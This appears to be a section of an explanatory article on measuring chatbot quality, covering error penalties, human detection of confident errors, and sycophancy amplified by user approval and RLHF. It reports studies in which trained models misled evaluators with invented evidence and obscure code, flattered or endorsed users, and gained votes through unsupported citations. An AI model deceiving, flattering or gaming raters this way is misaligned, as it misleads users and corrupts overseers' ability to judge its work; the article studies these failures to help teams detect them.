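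Larger models do better, though not well. The four models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more often as the penalty for errors rose, but without the consistency check, all four still scored below zero when the penalty was 3 or 9 points. The wording of the instruction matters for larger models too. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), researchers told models to skip a question whenever their confidence fell below a stated threshold. Their prompt for GPT-4o hardly worked on Gemma 3 27B, which skipped fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then generated 20 rewordings of the prompt, and with 13 of them, Gemma skipped more than 80% of questions when the threshold was 100%.

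#### The right penalty depends on the product

Kalai and colleagues accept this point, noting that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than misstating how much weight an elevator can carry. They propose stating a range of penalties for wrong answers in a benchmark and testing whether a model adapts to each.

A product team can estimate its own L, the harm from a wrong answer divided by the benefit of a right one. Suppose a right answer saves a shop $5 of staff time and a wrong one costs it $15 in shipping and apologies. Then L is 3, and the model should answer only when it is more than 75% confident. If an error about drug doses does 100 times as much harm as a right answer does good, the threshold is about 99%. These estimates will be rough, but for most products they are better than the one implied by scoring on accuracy, which treats an error as no worse than declining to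 answer.

No penalty can prevent an error that is well supported by the information available to the system, such as reply A when retrieval returns an outdated policy page.

### Current tests that subtract points

Some current tests already penalize errors. One of them, AA-Omniscience, consists of difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and business. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining to answer. When Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, launched the test in November 2025, even the best models scored only slightly above 0. The best scores have risen quickly since then.

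In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Gemini 4 Carbon leads the new version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%.

Which model looks best depends on the penalty for wrong answers. Fable 5.1's accuracy and net score imply that it answered about 22% of questions wrongly. Carbon gave a wrong answer on 11% of the questions it didn't get right. Combined with its net score, that implies it answered about 59% of all questions correctly and 5% wrongly. The table shows how the models score under three penalties, based on these approximate shares.

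| Cost of an error | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (accuracy) | 68 | 59 |
| 1 (published net score) | 46 | 54 |
| 3 | 2 | 45 |

A team building a brainstorming tool might reasonably prefer Fable 5.1, while a team whose chatbot explains insurance cover should seriously consider Carbon. When Fable 5.1 didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer about 70% of the time, so even a leading model often guesses instead of declining to answer.

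The company's version of a legal benchmark, Harvey LAB-AA v1.1, uses a harsher rule for longer work. Even a document that meets every grading criterion gets no credit if it contains a material claim that the source files don't support. This suits legal drafting, where one invented clause can ruin a contract, but a document with one invented clause gets the same score as a document with ten.

### How well people spot confident errors

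Confident errors would do less harm if readers noticed them. Three of the main experiments on whether readers do first appeared in 2023 or 2024, so they used models that are now old. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but the experiments also measured how people respond to wording, and a better model doesn't necessarily change that response.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared models' internal probabilities with readers' impressions. Each of 301 participants in the United States saw 40 questions from a multiple-choice exam set or a trivia set, along with a model's answer and, in most cases, its explanation. Participants estimated the probability that each answer was right without seeing the model's internal figure.

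The researchers used AUC (also called AUROC) to measure how well people and models could separate right answers from wrong ones. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Model | AUC, model's internal probability | AUC, readers of its usual explanations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models had useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but their explanations conveyed very little of it. On the multiple-choice questions, readers also overestimated the models' accuracy.

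In a second experiment, the researchers varied how sure the explanations sounded and how long they were. Participants trusted an answer less when it began "I am not sure", and they trusted long explanations more than short ones. The extra text did not help them tell correct answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the answer and a phrase about certainty, a difference small enough to be noise. If reply A explained at length why the shop values flexible returns, customers would probably believe it more.

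Most participants lacked expertise in the subjects, and the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure. Both made the task harder than judging ordinary chatbot answers. But customers are in a similar position when they ask the shop about a policy they don't know.

Assertive wording can mislead people even when their job is to find errors. In another experiment, Hosking and colleagues told five models to write either "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or cautiously and uncertainly. Paid workers, who were told to check claims on Wikipedia or Google, then marked factual errors. The researchers checked a smaller set themselves, about 60 texts in each style. These figures exclude refusals.

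| Style | Texts with factual errors, according to workers | Texts with factual errors, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Usual | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The workers found the fewest errors in the assertive texts, where the researchers found the most. The researchers' figures are imprecise because they cover about 60 texts per style, and the researchers knew what they were testing. Even so, they reported errors in the assertive texts at 11 times the workers' rate, too large a gap for sampling error to explain.

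Overall quality ratings also rose with assertiveness (correlation 0.68). Hosking and colleagues caution that causation could run in either direction, since people may see a good answer as more assertive.

Citations can have a similar effect. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 24,000 conversations in which people compared two models that could search the web, along with about 12,000 votes for the better answer. The number of citations influenced the votes even when the cited pages did not directly support the claims. Votes record preferences, so they don't prove that voters believed the unsupported claims, but a model can still gain votes by adding links, even if nobody opens them.

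### Training on approval can make errors more convincing

Raters' mistakes matter more when developers use the ratings to train the model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a language model's answers, a reward model learns to predict the ratings, and the developer trains the language model to produce answers with higher predicted ratings. This training does not penalize errors that raters can't spot.

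Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether the problem goes further. They trained small models of about 7 billion parameters on two tasks. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. They used two reward models for this task, one trained to imitate people's verdicts on such arguments and the other trained on general votes from Chatbot Arena. In the programming task, the model wrote code and was rewarded for passing two very simple tests, chosen to imitate how people checked code in a pilot study.

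People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which, and they earned more when they were right. For the reading task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per question. For the programming task, 10 students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests.

| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before → after |
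|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. On reading questions that the model got wrong both before and after training with the task-specific reward, evaluators accepted 41.0% of its answers before training and 65.1% after, which is worse than a coin flip on a question with two options. With the general reward, acceptance rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. In programming, acceptance of wrong programs rose by 18.3 percentage points.

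The evaluators' comments help explain why. The trained reading model selected or invented favorable evidence and built consistent arguments for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and made fewer of the mistakes people usually look for, so faulty programs passed the evaluators' tests.

The short time limits probably made the effect larger, and the models were small even by 2024 standards. But the design is still close to how companies collect feedback, because raters work quickly and users work even faster. Nobody designed these rewards to encourage deception.

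Later work supports part of the finding. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after RLHF. After training, more than 80% of its responses got a perfect rating from the evaluator, a 48% increase. In a test based on an online marketplace, the trained model also used more empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and true but misleading statements. These results support the link between higher ratings and misleading language, but they don't directly replicate the earlier finding because the experiment counted kinds of language rather than testing whether people accepted more wrong answers.

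### What a product team can do

#### Score abstentions separately

A team can report what share of its test questions the model answered correctly, answered wrongly and left unanswered. Accuracy alone doesn't separate wrong answers from unanswered questions. On SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini and o4-mini differed by less than 5 points in accuracy but by 56 points in wrong answers.

The team should also record whether each refusal was justified. It could write 50 questions that the shop's documents answer and 50 that they don't. Reply C is a mistake on the first set and the right response on the second. This test would expose a chatbot that declines 91% of both sets, as Moon's models did with ordinary trivia. For the same reason, Moon recommends reporting which questions a model answers as well as how many it declines.

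#### Weight errors by their cost

Penalizing errors can change which version a team releases, as both the consistency check and the Omniscience results show. The team often doesn't need to set a precise penalty. It can calculate the penalty at which two versions score equally, then decide whether its own errors deserve a larger or smaller one. On SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini overtakes o4-mini once the penalty exceeds 0.08 points per error, because its accuracy is only 4.6 percentage points lower while its error rate is 56 percentage points lower. For Fable 5.1 and Carbon, the break-even penalty is about 0.5 points.

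Changing the scoring rule doesn't make the chatbot follow it. Moon's results suggest that a team shouldn't rely on writing the threshold into the prompt. The team can instead use software to withhold any answer whose estimated probability of being right is below the threshold. This guarantees that raising the threshold never produces more answers.

But the estimates have to come from the product's own questions. The software threshold beat the "I abstain" instruction at t = 0.5 when Moon fitted the estimates to the test questions. When Moon instead fitted them to one trivia set and applied them to another, the threshold did worse than the instruction at t = 0.75. The shop would need labeled answers to real customer questions, and new ones when those questions change.

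#### Have experts check confident answers

Complaints and low ratings won't reveal errors that users never notice. The team therefore needs an expert with the current policy and enough time to check a random sample of unhedged answers, including those that users liked. Hosking and colleagues found many errors that paid workers had missed. In Wen and colleagues' study, evaluators under time pressure accepted most of the trained models' wrong answers to reading questions. Neither study tested expert sampling in a live product, but both show how much a quick check by non-experts can miss.

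If an expert checks 200 of the shop chatbot's unhedged answers and finds 15 wrong, the chatbot is wrong about 7.5% of the time when it sounds confident, give or take about 4 points. The shop can compare this with the error rate in a separate sample of hedged answers. If that rate is also 7.5%, the chatbot's "I think" doesn't help customers judge whether an answer is right.

If a model's internal probability is informative, the team can match the wording of its answers to it. Steyvers and colleagues estimated the effect of doing this by keeping only the ratings in which an explanation's tone fit the model's internal probability. Readers in those cases were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, since knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't supply the right one. A shop that admits doubt in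 its replies therefore also has to direct customers to another source of help, such as the policy page or a member of staff.

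## User approval and its preference for agreement

A company can collect thumbs, hearts and preference votes from real customers at almost no cost and without a reference answer. But users often rate an answer before they can know whether it is right, and they tend to approve of answers that confirm what they already believe or hope, as reply A does.

### What each signal records

Suppose the shop's software displays a feedback request as soon as the chatbot answers the returns question. The table shows how each signal becomes a metric and how the customer might respond.

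| Signal | Usual metric | Reply A (wrong) | Reply B (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs | Thumbs-up as a share of all thumbs | Up | Down, or no rating |
| Reaction | Hearts per 1,000 replies | Possibly a heart | None |
| Star rating | Average from 1 to 5 | 5 | 2 or 3 |
| Preference vote | Share of comparisons won | Wins | Loses |
| Implicit signal | Share of replies that users thank, correct or rephrase | "Great, thanks!" | "But I only opened them yesterday" |

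Reactions often have no negative version, so a count of hearts, like the Love reactions Meta has used, can't distinguish customers who disliked a reply from those who ignored it. An average star rating of 4.0 could mean that every customer gave four stars, or that three-quarters gave five and a quarter gave one. In a preference vote, as in a judge model's pairwise comparison, one answer wins even if both are wrong.

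Implicit signals come from what users write or do next. Users don't have to rate anything, but someone has to interpret the signals. For example, staying in a conversation looks like approval. *Characterizing the spiral*, an article on delusions associated with AI use, cites research by Moore and colleagues in which conversations tended to continue when chatbots endorsed users' delusions. A team that counted long conversations as a success would have given those chats high scores.

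### Who rates, and which errors they notice

Most answers never get a rating, and the users who rate may differ from those who don't. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) warn in *Who's in Charge?* that ratings of Anthropic's Claude chatbot may over-represent conversations with problems. The mix of rated conversations can also change as models improve, because users have fewer basic failures to complain about and other kinds of conversation make up more of the ratings.

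A larger problem is that users can only complain about errors they notice. Suppose the shop's chatbot gives 10,000 answers, 2,000 of them wrong, and customers notice 500 of the errors. They give a thumbs-down to 2% of the errors they notice and a thumbs-up to 1% of all other answers. That produces 10 thumbs-down and 95 thumbs-up, so approval is 95 out of 105, or 90%, while accuracy is 80%. The table compares this with two other cases.

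| Case | Errors | Noticed | Thumbs-down | Thumbs-up | Approval | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers notice a quarter of errors | 2,000 | 500 | 10 | 95 | 90% | 80% |
| Customers notice no errors | 2,000 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100% | 80% |
| Half as many errors, all noticed | 1,000 | 1,000 | 20 | 90 | 82% | 90% |

The most accurate chatbot in the table has the lowest approval. If n is the share of answers in which users notice an error, u the rate of thumbs-up on other answers and d the rate of thumbs-down on noticed errors, then

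approval = u(1 − n) / [u(1 − n) + dn].

The formula for user approval doesn't include accuracy, so a team can raise approval by reducing errors or by making them harder to spot. Wen and colleagues found that training on approval can have the second effect.

The calculation assumes that customers never give a correct answer a thumbs-down. If 500 of the correct answers were unwelcome, like reply B, and 2% of those also got a thumbs-down, the totals would be 20 thumbs-down and 90 thumbs-up, or 82% approval. If the chatbot then replaced those 500 answers with pleasant errors like reply A, and nobody noticed the errors at the time, approval would return to 90% while accuracy fell from 80% to 75%.

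A small number of ratings also makes the metric noisy. With 105 ratings, an approval of 90% has a margin of error of about 6 points, so a change of 3 or 4 points from one week to the next means little. That margin assumes the ratings are independent, but a few people may supply many of them. One angry customer who gives ten more thumbs-down would lower approval from 90% to 83%. The shop can reduce this effect by counting each customer once, but the metric will still cover only the customers who choose to rate.

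### Feedback in what users write next

Most users never press a rating button, but many show in their next message what they thought of an answer. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied such messages in two public conversation datasets, LMSYS and WildChat. They sorted the feedback into praise and four kinds of negative feedback: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, pointing out an error and correcting it, and asking for missing information.

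They labeled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. Feedback made up more than half of the messages later in a conversation. Most of it was negative, and praise was rare. The true share of feedback is probably lower, at least in LMSYS, because the LMSYS conversations they used came from a set that earlier researchers had labeled as containing feedback.

Teams can't read every message, so they would need software to find the feedback. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to label whole conversations, it found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. A newer model would probably do better, but the task is also hard for people. When two of the researchers labeled the same conversations, their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.70 on whether a message contained feedback and 0.60 on the kind of feedback.

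Even correctly identified praise can mislead a team that treats it as a sign of quality. Prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average in both collections. Liu and colleagues read these prompts and found that users often praised a model for answering an inappropriate request instead of refusing it. In LMSYS, some users also praised the model to encourage it to do something harmful.

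Negative feedback has a different problem. It often reflects a wish the user had not expressed. Liu and colleagues had a stronger model rewrite answers that had drawn complaints, once using the complaint and once using only the original question. A reward model preferred the complaint-based version in 48% of cases when given the complaint, but in 19% when given only the original question. So an answer that satisfies a complaint can be a worse answer to the question as first asked. A customer who replies to B with "But I only opened them yesterday" is adding a fact that doesn't matter under the shop's policy, and a team that logged the message as a correction would mark a correct answer as wrong.

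### What counts as sycophancy

Researchers use "sycophancy" for several kinds of unwarranted agreement or validation. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) lists behaviors including agreeing with a false claim, praising a user too much, and withholding a correction.

A reply can be polite without being sycophantic. Reply B begins with "Sorry" and still tells the customer that the window has closed. Deferring to users on matters of taste isn't sycophantic either. If a customer prefers white headphones to black ones, the chatbot can agree without getting any fact wrong.

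Personalization is harder to separate from sycophancy. A chatbot that looks up a customer's order and mentions its warranty is using personal information well. If it uses the same information to tell a loyal customer that the 30-day limit doesn't apply, when it does, it is being sycophantic. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, point out that the more a model knows about a user, the better it can tailor its agreement. As their title indicates, personalization made models more emotionally accommodating, but its effect on their independence of judgment depended on the role they were playing.

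Some sycophantic replies contain no checkable false statement. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "social sycophancy" for affirming the user's actions, perspective or self-image. If someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and the chatbot answers "You did what's right for you", the reply disagrees with the literal statement but still validates the person. This form matters most for products that give personal advice, where usually no policy page settles the question.

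### Testing for sycophancy

The standard test changes the view that the user states and keeps the facts the same. The shop could ask its chatbot two versions of the returns question:

- "I bought these headphones 40 days ago, so I can still return them, right?"
- "I bought these headphones 40 days ago, so it's too late to return them, right?"

The correct answer in both cases is to refuse the return. The effect of the customer's view is the share of replies that allow the return when the customer hopes for it, minus the share that allow it when the customer expects a refusal. If the chatbot wrongly allows the return in 30 of 100 runs of the hopeful version and 5 of 100 runs of the other, the effect is 25 points, give or take about 10. A preference for agreement can't explain the 5 errors in the second version, so the team should look for another cause, such as an old policy page.

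The shop should also test a purchase made 20 days ago, which the customer can return. Otherwise, a chatbot that refuses every return would pass. A neutral version, "Can I return these headphones?", shows how often the chatbot is wrong when the customer expresses no view. The way users phrase their input also changes how sycophantic a model is, according to *Ask Don't Tell*, a summary of research at the UK AI Security Institute.

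In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) ran several published versions of this test on GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model. With no special instructions, the model chose the answer matching the user's stated opinion 72% to 80% of the time on three sets of two-option questions. A model that ignored the user's opinion would average 50%. Many of these questions are about philosophy or politics and have no agreed answer, so the result shows that the model followed the user's opinion, not that it made mistakes.

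In another test, the user shared an argument, a piece of mathematical work or a poem and asked for feedback. When the user said they really liked the work, the model's feedback was more positive than its feedback on the same work without that remark in 95% of the comparisons that were not ties. When the user said they disliked it, the feedback was more positive in 2%.

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) describes a third kind of test, in which researchers challenge the model's answer. They often ask "Are you sure?" and measure whether the model changes its answer. Correcting a wrong answer is an improvement, so the test should count only changes from right to wrong. A user who offers new evidence also gives the model a good reason to reconsider.

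For moral questions, Naveed and Fain used 1,591 pairs of stories that describe the same conflict from opposite sides. In 25% of the pairs, the model told both sides that they were not in the wrong. Researchers don't have to decide who was right to use this test, because the two answers conflict.

The tests don't always give the same result. Naveed and Fain also prompted the model to put agreement ahead of accuracy. With this prompt, it contradicted itself in 63% of the moral pairs and abandoned correct answers more often, but its feedback on work that users liked was no more flattering than without it. A company that runs only the "Are you sure?" test could therefore miss a chatbot that praises every draft.

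### Thumbs on half a million Claude conversations

Sharma and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, conducted the largest study of approval in live use. They looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning those that could distort users' beliefs, values or actions. The table gives an example of each kind of distortion.

| What the conversation could distort | Example |
|---|---|
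| Beliefs | The chatbot confirms a user's theory that colleagues and the government are spying on them |
| Value judgments | The user asks whether a partner is abusive and accepts the chatbot's verdict without further thought |
| Actions | The user sends romantic messages exactly as the chatbot wrote them |

These categories overlap with sycophancy but are broader. Sycophantic validation was the most common way a chatbot could distort a user's beliefs, and outright fabrication was rare.

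The researchers sampled more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and another graded the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. For all three kinds, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. The pattern held across subject areas, so it doesn't simply reflect more generous ratings for chats about relationships.

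Sharma and colleagues next looked for signs that a distortion had happened. Conversations in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief also got more thumbs-up than average, while those with signs of distorted values or actions got far fewer. They attribute the difference to regret. A user who has sent a message written by the chatbot may come back and write "it wasn't me", but a user who believes a false theory has no reason to complain.

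This comparison is partly circular. The researchers identified distorted actions largely by users' expressions of regret, and people who regret following advice are unlikely to give it a thumbs-up. They identified false beliefs from remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which come from users who are already pleased and so likely to give one. This problem affects the results for potential distortion less, because they don't require the user to say how things turned out.

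The study has other limits. Each rating covers a whole conversation, so a user may have liked a different part of it. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. The classifier was within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale. An error of one level, between mild and moderate, changes whether the study counts a conversation. The findings cover only users of one company's chatbot who chose to rate their conversations.

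Conversations like these are uncommon. In a separate sample of 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025, severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076%, or about one in 1,300. When moderate cases and all three kinds are included, the rate was about 8% for conversations about relationships and lifestyle and below 1% for those about software development. The effect would barely change a coding assistant's approval score, but it is a much greater concern for a product that gives relationship advice.

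#### Whether a reward model corrects the ratings

Companies rarely train a model on raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone, so Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model shares users' apparent preferences. They had a model write 3,600 conversations that invited a distorting reply and kept the 360 most likely to produce one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each. The researchers then took increasingly large groups of these replies and picked the one in each group that a reward model scored highest.

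The reward model had been trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers, but choosing replies by its scores didn't change the rate of distorting replies by much. The rate fell between those of two simulated reward models, one that always avoided such replies when it could and one that always chose them. The prompts were artificial, and the grader that identified distorting replies sometimes classified replies differently when there was no apparent difference between them.

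### Experiments on agreement and approval

Randomized experiments can show whether agreement causes approval, but thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from live use can't, because people who receive agreeable replies may differ from those who don't.

Cheng and colleagues first measured how often 11 models endorse what users have done. They report that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, but this figure is a gap in percentage points. Their 2025 preprint reports that, on general advice questions, the models endorsed the user in 87% of cases on average and people did in 39%. This is a gap of 48 points, but the models endorsed users more than twice as often as people did.

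Those percentages leave out replies that took no explicit position, which made up 57% to 86% of answers, depending on the model. GPT-5 endorsed the user in 39% of all its answers, compared with 12% for people. Two of the smaller models were close to the human rate. A second dataset contained posts in which a Reddit community had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of these cases on average.

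Three experiments with 2,405 participants then tested the effect on people. In two, participants imagined being in a conflict where an online community had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized what they had done. In the third, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The table shows how much the endorsing version changed their answers, in points on a seven-point scale.

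| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends | Rated quality of the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labeled as AI or human | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 |

Participants also trusted the endorsing version more and were more willing to use it again. Neither a warmer tone nor a label identifying the reply as AI made a significant difference to how much the reply swayed them. In letters to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had read criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an endorsement.

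Participants didn't seem to see the endorsing version as biased. In the preprint's analysis of their written comments, 7% described it as objective or fair, and 8% said the same of the critical version. A survey question about the chatbot's fairness would therefore be a poor way to detect the bias.

The experiments had no neutral condition. In the live chats, the researchers instructed the critical chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so some of the difference in ratings may come from dislike of that verdict rather than a preference for agreement. Cheng and colleagues explain that participants often took neutral replies as approval, which makes a neutral version hard to design. The live study also deliberately used ambiguous conflicts, so the endorsing chatbot may sometimes have been right.

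#### Adding an ordinary chatbot to the comparison

Naveed and Fain randomly assigned 200 people to discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day workweek should be standard, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. They instructed one version to judge claims on their merits while staying respectful, another to be supportive, with room for gentle criticism, and a third to put agreement first. They gave the fourth no special instructions.

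| Version | Accuracy on neutral questions | Accuracy after a user argued for wrong answers | Satisfaction compared with the objective version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53.0% | 81.9% | – |
| Ordinary | 54.3% | 59.6% | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 53.6% | 44.7% | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 53.6% | 8.7% | +0.52 |

The satisfaction figures are points on a five-point scale. A team that relied on them would have rejected the version that best kept to the truth under pressure. The ordinary version and the strongly sycophantic one were indistinguishable on satisfaction, although the ordinary version was right about seven times as often when a user pushed back. Ratings of respect followed the same pattern.

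Naveed and Fain measured accuracy on separate questions, and the policy discussions had no correct answers, so the participants never saw the errors in the third column. The study therefore doesn't show that people prefer wrong answers. It also can't separate the effect of agreement from the effect of tone, since the objective version may have seemed colder as well as less agreeable.

In a second study, 198 people drafted two emails and revised them using the chatbot's feedback. People who used the objective version added about 15 words on average, compared with 7 to 9 for the others, but the quality of the final emails didn't differ detectably. An AI grader scored the emails, and the task may have been too easy to reveal a difference.

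People who try several chatbot styles still tend to choose the agreeable one. In one of the studies in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot and picked the one they most wanted to continue with. The sycophantic one got 54.6% of the choices, where an even split would give 33%, though nearly half of the participants chose one of the other two. Those who chose the sycophantic chatbot tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. A preference vote records only the choice, so a team that uses one can't tell whether users found the advice useful or felt understood.

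### Why flattery sometimes lowers trust

Some evidence suggests that users don't always prefer agreement. *Flattering to Deceive* describes an experiment in which one group answered factual questions with the help of a version of ChatGPT built to be sycophantic, while another used the standard version. People given the sycophantic version reported trusting it less and were less likely to keep using it.

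The best explanation for the conflict is probably whether users could check the answers. Someone who knows the answer to a factual question, or looks it up, can see that the chatbot is only agreeing. In Cheng and colleagues' live study, the question was who had behaved badly in a private argument, which no participant could look up.

User ratings can miss a chatbot's failures even when a task has a right answer, because users may not be able to tell whether they have found it. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), 557 people tried to work out a hidden rule with help from a chatbot. An ordinary chatbot made them more confident but less likely to find the rule. They had no way to notice this during the task, so they had no reason to rate the chatbot lower.

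Approval also depends on what the sycophantic chatbot is compared with. Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement with condemnation, and endorsement got clearly higher approval. Naveed and Fain compared a more sycophantic chatbot with an ordinary one that was already agreeable, and found no gain in approval. *Flattering to Deceive* also added flattery to a similarly agreeable chatbot. Approval may rise as a chatbot moves from critical to agreeable, then level off or fall as the flattery becomes obvious.

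People can recognize strong sycophancy when asked about it in a survey. In an experiment for *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), a questionnaire for measuring how sycophantic a chatbot seems, participants gave highly sycophantic chatbots sycophancy scores 2.3 standard deviations above those of less sycophantic ones. But users clicking a thumbs button aren't asked about sycophancy, and they may still enjoy flattery when they recognize it.

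Agreement also doesn't always push people toward more extreme positions. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that an ordinary chatbot was sycophantic on average across 30 tasks, but talking to it made people's choices less polarized. A team therefore has to measure approval and harm separately.

### Separating approval from agreement

The shop can check whether its approval score favors agreement. It takes a sample of rated replies, has an expert mark each one right or wrong, and records whether the reply told the customer what they hoped to hear. The results might look like this invented example.

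| | Reply agrees with the customer | Reply disagrees with the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 95% approval | 70% approval |
| Wrong | 90% approval | 40% approval |

Approval contains some information about accuracy here, since correct replies score higher in both columns. But a wrong reply that agrees gets 20 points more approval than a correct one that disagrees. If a new prompt raises the overall score, the shop should check whether the chatbot became more accurate or just agreed more often. With about 100 ratings a week, some of the four cells will be small, so the shop would need to pool several weeks of data.

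Asking for the rating after the return should have gone through can also help, because by then a customer who got reply A knows that it was wrong. Fewer people will respond to a late survey, and some errors never come to light, so late ratings don't replace checks by an expert.

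## How feedback from deployment makes models more sycophantic

Users tend to approve of agreement, so a company that acts on their approval can unintentionally make its product more sycophantic. A developer can train a model on user ratings. A company can A/B test several versions and release the one users like best. A team that doesn't train models can still rewrite its prompt or switch to another model to raise its ratings. Few product teams train models, but any team can run A/B tests and edit prompts, and every team inherits the results of its provider's training.

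### How training enlarges a small preference

Developers who train a model on ratings usually reward answers with high predicted ratings and penalize the model for drifting far from its starting point. If training strikes the best possible balance between the reward and the penalty, then

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(reward/β),

where β sets the strength of the drift penalty and the sign ∝ means "proportional to". A small β lets the model change more.

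Suppose the shop's chatbot is equally likely to answer the returns question with reply A, which wrongly allows the return, or reply B, which correctly refuses it. The reward model scores reply A 0.2 higher. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of reply A by exp(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4, which raises its probability from 50% to 88%.

A reward gap of 0.2 can come from a very mild preference. Developers often turn comparisons into rewards with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers reply A is 1/(1 + exp(−gap)), or 55% for a gap of 0.2. Training has therefore turned a 55–45 split among raters into an 88–12 split among the model's answers. The table shows how the result depends on β and on how often the model gave reply A before training.

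| β | Odds of reply A multiplied by | New probability, starting from 50% | New probability, starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 55% | 6% |
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 73% | 13% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 88% | 28% |
| 0.05 | 54.6 | 98% | 74% |

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out the general condition. Take a question on which the user is wrong. Let p be the share of the old model's answers that agree with the user, and let m₁ and m₀ be the averages of exp(reward/β) over the agreeing and the correcting answers. (Their own β is the inverse of this one.) Training changes the share of agreeing answers by

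p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z, where Z = p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀.

Agreement rises exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. In the example, it rises by 0.25 × (7.4 − 1)/4.2 = 0.38, from 50% to 88%. The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when the old model almost never agrees with the mistake, so its agreement rate changes little.

The condition compares averages of exponentials, which a few very high rewards can dominate. Suppose every correct refusal scores 0, while 90% of agreeing answers score −0.1 and the other 10%, which are unusually charming, score 0.4. Agreeing answers then score lower on average. With β = 1, training slightly reduces agreement, from 50% to 49%. With β = 0.1, it raises agreement to 85%, though a developer who compared only the average rewards would expect agreement to fall.

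Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score agreement with a user's mistake above correction. They used factual questions on which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes the model's first answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then generated several new answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As they generated more answers, the ones they kept became more sycophantic on the questions where agreement had scored higher, and less sycophantic on the rest. Optimization can therefore increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on the ratings the reward is based on.

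Users' ratings may favor agreement more than paid workers' ratings do. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the question also rates the answer, because that person may hold the mistaken belief that the answer agrees with. For example, a customer who hopes to return headphones may wrongly believe the return is allowed, and may rate an answer that agrees more highly than a paid rater would. Shapira and colleagues did not test this conjecture, and their theory assumes unlimited rating data and perfect training.

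### Meta's training on Love reactions

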